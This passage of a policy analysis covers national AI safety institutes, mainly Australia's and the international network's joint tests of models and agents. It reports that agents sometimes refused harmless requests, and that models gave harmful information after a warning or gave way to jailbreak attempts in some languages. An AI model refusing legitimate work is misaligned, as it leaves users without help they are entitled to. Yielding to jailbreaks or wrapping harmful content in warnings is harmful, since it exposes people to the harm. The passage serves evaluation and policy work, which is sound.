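Australia's institute comes closest to putting advice first. Its three goals are to support regulators and agencies as they respond to AI risks, to test models, and to shape AI governance in Australia's interests. In the 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*, assistant technology minister Charlton said that the institute works closely with regulators "without being a regulator itself". Australia leaves most rules about AI to the agencies that already oversee medicines, workplaces, consumer protection and online safety, so the institute has many officials to advise.

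Charlton also said that Australia's AI Safety Institute had tested frontier models in its first month, but did not say which ones or whether it got them before release. The institute has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers, according to its *About us* page. These agreements might provide some early access, although Britain's experience suggests that Australia should not rely on it.

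The department commissioned the institute's first publication from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026). The report covers what can go wrong when AI agents from different organisations interact. This is a sensible subject for a country without a frontier developer, because businesses anywhere can create the problem by connecting agents they have bought.

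The regulator that Australia proposed in November 2026 would considerably change the work of the country's AI safety institute. Piper Alderman say the institute would provide technical expertise and oversight, while Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it would carry out the independent assessments of models. If so, a country with no leading developer would have a legal right to test models, which the UK institute lacks. Companies could still avoid the tests by staying out of Australia.

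The institute's current budget looks too small for that job. The law would need skilled professionals, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Australia could use the right selectively, assessing a few models itself and relying on partners' results for the rest.

### The international network

Governments announced a network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Its members first met that November in San Francisco, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the founding statement but did not become members. The membership was unchanged in July 2026 and did not include India.

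In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from its name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they also changed its mandate. The narrower focus on measurement may have made it easier to keep the United States involved, since the Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own center.

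The network ran its first three joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States helped lead the first, but the reports on the other two list every member except the United States as a participant.

### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's institute led the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

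A third model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the participating institutes then graded the answers again, with each institute taking one to three languages. They judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15 points.

Jailbreaks were the models' main weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, one by about 8 points and the other by about 14.

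The choice of grader made a large difference. Human graders disagreed with the grading model on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, most often because an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one case, the prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The grading model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

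The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the gap between English and any other language. Some disagreements may have cancelled out, so the average score could have changed by less. Even so, an institute that relied on automatic grading could easily mistake a grading error for a difference between languages.

The institutes also checked whether the technical set-up affected the results. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests separately on slightly different systems. Singapore repeated some tests, then settled on a single run for each language because the repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough.

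Other problems needed local knowledge. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016. The request was harmless there, so a refusal would not have been evidence of safety.

### The third exercise

The third exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK institute led the work on cyberattacks. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation.

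*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the fraud and leakage tests, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. The agents did not necessarily do harm in the tasks they failed, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not use its tools properly. The pass rate would therefore mislead a minister who read it as a safety score.

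South Korea and France used the exercise to study the testing method. The Korean institute varied "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, although one larger model did worse on fraud. France noticed that the grading model had to judge whether each task was malicious. The testers already knew the answer, so France wrote simpler instructions for the grading model.

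Automated grading was even less reliable than in the second exercise. The better grading model disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but they were stricter than the human graders in Mandarin. Seah and colleagues caution that each language had only 156 tasks and that the results came from single runs.

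### The case for specialisation

The joint tests already involved some specialisation. Each institute graded the languages it knew, so none had to hire fluent speakers of all ten. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that countries could go further and divide the work by region or theme. One institute might specialise in fraud and another in medical uses, and they would share the results. CSIS also expects savings if members stop duplicating each other's research, but notes that cooperation takes staff time.

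A small institute can specialise most easily where it has an advantage that money can't quickly buy. Kenya's officials know which scams Kenyans face, and Japan's know when a model's refusal sounds natural in Japanese. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes a more ambitious speciality for Australia, verifying that countries keep their AI arms control commitments. That would require other countries' consent and probably much better access to models than Australia has now.

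Secrecy limits what institutes can share. They can share a fraud test freely, but a test for chemical weapons might help an attacker, and a developer may object if a tester passes on details of an unreleased model. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's July 2026 paper recommends as much transparency as possible while withholding dangerous data and jailbreak methods. A partner country might then receive only a conclusion, so its ministers would have to trust the foreign tester.

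Unequal access causes a similar problem. If the UK institute specialised in cyberattacks for the whole network, everyone would depend on its relations with American companies and the White House. An institute could also stop sharing for political reasons, as the US center did when officials stopped it from publishing assessments. The network would be safer if at least two institutes could run each important test. Some duplication also helps catch mistakes, which is why Japan and Australia reran part of Singapore's work.

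Duplicated standards work is easier to avoid. CSIS points out that the G7, the United Nations, the OECD, ISO and others compete for the time of the same few government experts. The network's July 2026 guidance builds on NIST's guideline on automated benchmarks and adds advice on drawing out a model's full abilities. A small institute could adopt both documents and focus on what they leave out, such as tests in a local language.

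A country that specialises still needs a few generalists at home. A minister can't use a foreign report on a model's hacking ability to find out which of the country's hospitals run vulnerable software. France's July 2026 paper suggests a good way to choose what to test on a small budget. An institute should first ask what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change that decision. It should then start with light tests and go deeper only if it finds something.

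In most countries without leading AI companies, an institute's main job should be advising the government, with enough testing of released models to keep that advice accurate. It can take most of its standards from abroad. France is a partial exception because Mistral is based there, and officials can seek early access to its models.

### Britain's offer to other countries

On 30 November 2026 Burnham said he was opening the "capabilities and expertise" of the UK institute to other countries. The announcement from 10 Downing Street did not specify which countries could apply, what they would receive or who would pay. Australia and Canada already have partnerships with the institute. Charlton said the agreements Australia signed with the UK and Canada in May covered testing methods, expertise and intelligence on risks.

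British testers could help a new institute considerably by explaining why they read transcripts by hand, or by helping it build an isolated environment before its agents cause an incident. They would not need a developer's permission to do this. Results of tests on unreleased models are harder to share because developers expect confidentiality.

Britain's offer might also strain the institute, because the experts who run the hardest tests would have to spend time training partners. But a partner that learned to test released models in its own languages could eventually save the institute some work, and would find problems that British testers would probably miss.
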